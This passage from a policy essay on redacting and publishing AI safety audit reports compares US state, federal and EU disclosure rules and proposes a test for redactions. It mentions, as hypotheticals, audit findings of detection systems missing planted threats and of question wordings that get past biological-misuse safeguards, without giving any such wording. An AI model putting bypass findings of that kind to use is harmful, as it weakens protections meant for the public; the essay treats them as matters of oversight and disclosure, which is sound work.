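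Illinois has the weakest arrangement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the developer sends a redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If they ask to see the report, they again get it "with redactions". The Attorney General may therefore have to decide whether to sue without having read the most important pages. The act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests but never gives the state a right to receive one. Legislators could add that right in a sentence.

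The U.S. House of Representatives' bill doesn't require developers to publish the IVO's verdict on their planned repairs, even though the verdict is due within 21 days of the IVO's report, in time for the report's publication on day 30. The verdict goes to the Under Secretary, and IVO material sent to the Under Secretary is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public might therefore learn that a safeguard was inadequate without learning whether the IVO thought the repair would work.

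Article 42 of the Digital Services Act gives companies more time, but it is stricter about secrecy. A company that removes something from the public version of its audit report must send the complete report to the regulators, with its reasons for each removal. Someone who doesn't work for the company or the auditor can then compare the two versions.

The standard template covers companies' own transparency reports rather than audits. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* set the format, contents and reporting periods, and companies published the first reports under it in early 2026. The largest services must report at least every six months in a machine-readable spreadsheet format, according to the text reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. The European Commission says it is now easy to compare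 platforms' decisions on issues such as scams and the protection of minors. The reports also use the same categories as a public database of moderation decisions, so anyone can check one against the other.

AI companies could use a similar form, with some changes. The EU's form has free-text boxes, such as "Safeguards applied to the use of automated means" (quoted by the law blog Inside Global Tech), which a company can fill with a vague paragraph. The Digital Services Act's list of required contents for these reports also omits warnings to the police about threats to life. OpenAI, which has published yearly reports under the act, could therefore comply twice a year without ever disclosing how many of these warnings it has made.

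*Transparency Reports*, from the Czech regulator CTU, tells companies filling in the form to enter 0 if something could have happened but didn't, and to leave the box empty if it couldn't have happened. A form for AI companies should use the same rule and add a third option, "not measured". For example, a zero would be misleading if a company made no referrals in a country where none of its reviewers read the language.

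### Helping attackers and exposing users

Some findings could teach people how to avoid detection. If an auditor reported that a company catches 90% of threats in English but only 30% in another language, an attacker could switch languages. But speakers of that language have an interest in knowing that the system protects them poorly, and publishing the finding would pressure the company to hire reviewers.

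Delaying publication, as some computer security researchers do, is a partial solution. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An auditor could likewise withhold the name of the language for 90 days. In the meantime, the auditor would state in the public version that it had found one serious gap in detection, that the regulator had the details, and when they would be published. If the company has not fixed a weakness in time and it could help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator should be able to extend the delay, because publishing the details would show people how to get round the safeguard.

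Small numbers can identify people. If a report lists one referral in a small country that quarter, for a threat against a child, neighbours may know who was referred. Press coverage makes this easier, as it would for the Brazilian man. Replacing small numbers with a dash isn't always enough. Suppose a company reports 200 referrals, with 140 in the United States, 32 in Canada, 26 in Britain and a dash for Ireland. Anyone can subtract to find that Ireland had two. The company should combine small countries into one group, and the regulator can see each country's figure in the full version.

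OpenAI's anonymised examples will carry the same risk. Removing a user's name from an unusual story does little to protect them if their family would recognise it. The company could change some details or merge several cases, as long as it says so. The auditor should check that the examples are typical, because a company choosing its own will probably prefer cases where it stopped a plot.

### When a figure becomes a target

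When people judge a company by a number, its staff have a reason to improve that number in whatever way is easiest, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Referral counts are especially vulnerable because critics might attack a company for making too few referrals or too many.

In the example above, 278 people deserved a referral to the police, and staff referred 180 of them, along with 20 harmless users. If politicians demanded more referrals, the company could refer another 200 harmless users. Its total would double to 400, but it would still miss 98 people, and 55% of its referrals would be unjustified. If privacy campaigners demanded fewer, it could cut the total to 100 by referring only the most obvious cases. If 95 of those were justified, the unjustified share would fall from 10% to 5%, but the company would miss 183 people, or 66% of those it should have referred.

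Publishing the miss rate and the share of unjustified referrals together would expose both tricks, but a company could still improve its miss rate by changing its referral rule. If it stopped referring threats without a date, many of the 98 would no longer count as misses, though they would be just as dangerous. A company that loosened its rule so that more threats qualified for referral, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge, would look worse because it would have more misses to report. The auditor should therefore judge the sample under both this year's rule and last year's, and publish both results.

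Response times can also be misleading, because staff can meet a one-hour target by sending the police a report before reading the whole conversation, or by measuring from when a reviewer opens the case instead of when the software flags it. The auditor should define when timing starts and check whether fast referrals are less accurate than slow ones.

Each year, the auditor could also choose two extra figures after the audited period has ended, such as the miss rate at weekends or for chats in Spanish, so that the company can't prepare for them. The other measures should stay the same so that readers can compare one year with another. Regulators should avoid setting a target for the number of referrals, since nobody knows how many dangerous users there are.

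### A test for redactions

Redactions are hardest to judge when they concern safeguards that failed, because a description of the failure may help an attacker and will embarrass the company. The federal bill makes these redactions even harder to judge by letting developers remove details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms". Almost every finding in a safety audit is about such a mechanism, so a company could cite this provision to justify removing nearly anything.

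A better rule would let the company remove a passage only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Could someone use the passage to cause a harm that the company can name?
2. Is the information still unknown to the people who might misuse it?
3. Is this the smallest cut that would prevent the harm?
4. Would someone who read only the public version still reach the same conclusion about the company?

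Suppose the auditor wrote that the software missed 12 of 40 planted threats because its list lacked six common phrases. The company could remove the six phrases from the published report, because they would help an attacker, but it could not remove the 12 misses or the reason for them. If the auditor wrote that executives released a model before its biological weapons test had finished, the company could not remove any of that, because it would embarrass the executives but not help an attacker.

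An unrepaired weakness is harder to report. If the auditor found a wording of questions that gets past the protections against biological misuse, publishing the wording would be dangerous, but cutting the whole finding would make the company look safer than it is. The company would have to replace the passage with something like "one critical weakness in the protections against biological misuse, unrepaired after 60 days; the regulator has the details".

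The test can't settle every dispute over trade secrets. When Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, readers could still learn METR's conclusion but not check it. A redaction like that might pass all four questions and still make the report much less useful. The public version should therefore identify the conclusions that rest mainly on evidence readers can't see.

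The company should propose the redactions, because it knows its secrets best, and give a reason for each. The auditor should then apply the test, because the auditor knows what each passage shows about the company. HB 4705 in Illinois would have given auditors a similar job. But an auditor whom the company pays shouldn't make the final decision. If the two disagree, or anyone else challenges a redaction, a public authority with the full text should decide within 30 days.

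The FRONTIER Act already contains part of this procedure. If the Under Secretary, the federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction in an IVO's report is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days. The bill doesn't give this right to the IVO, journalists or researchers, and the review doesn't cover compliance audits. It is also unclear whether state attorneys general would receive the full reports. If they receive only the redacted ones, they may struggle to tell what is missing. Letting the public ask for a review would bring some frivolous requests, but the authority could reject most of them quickly by comparing the full and redacted reports.

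The public version should also show where each cut is and how long it is. If a company has removed 40 of the 60 pages on biological weapons, readers should be able to see that, even if every cut is justified.
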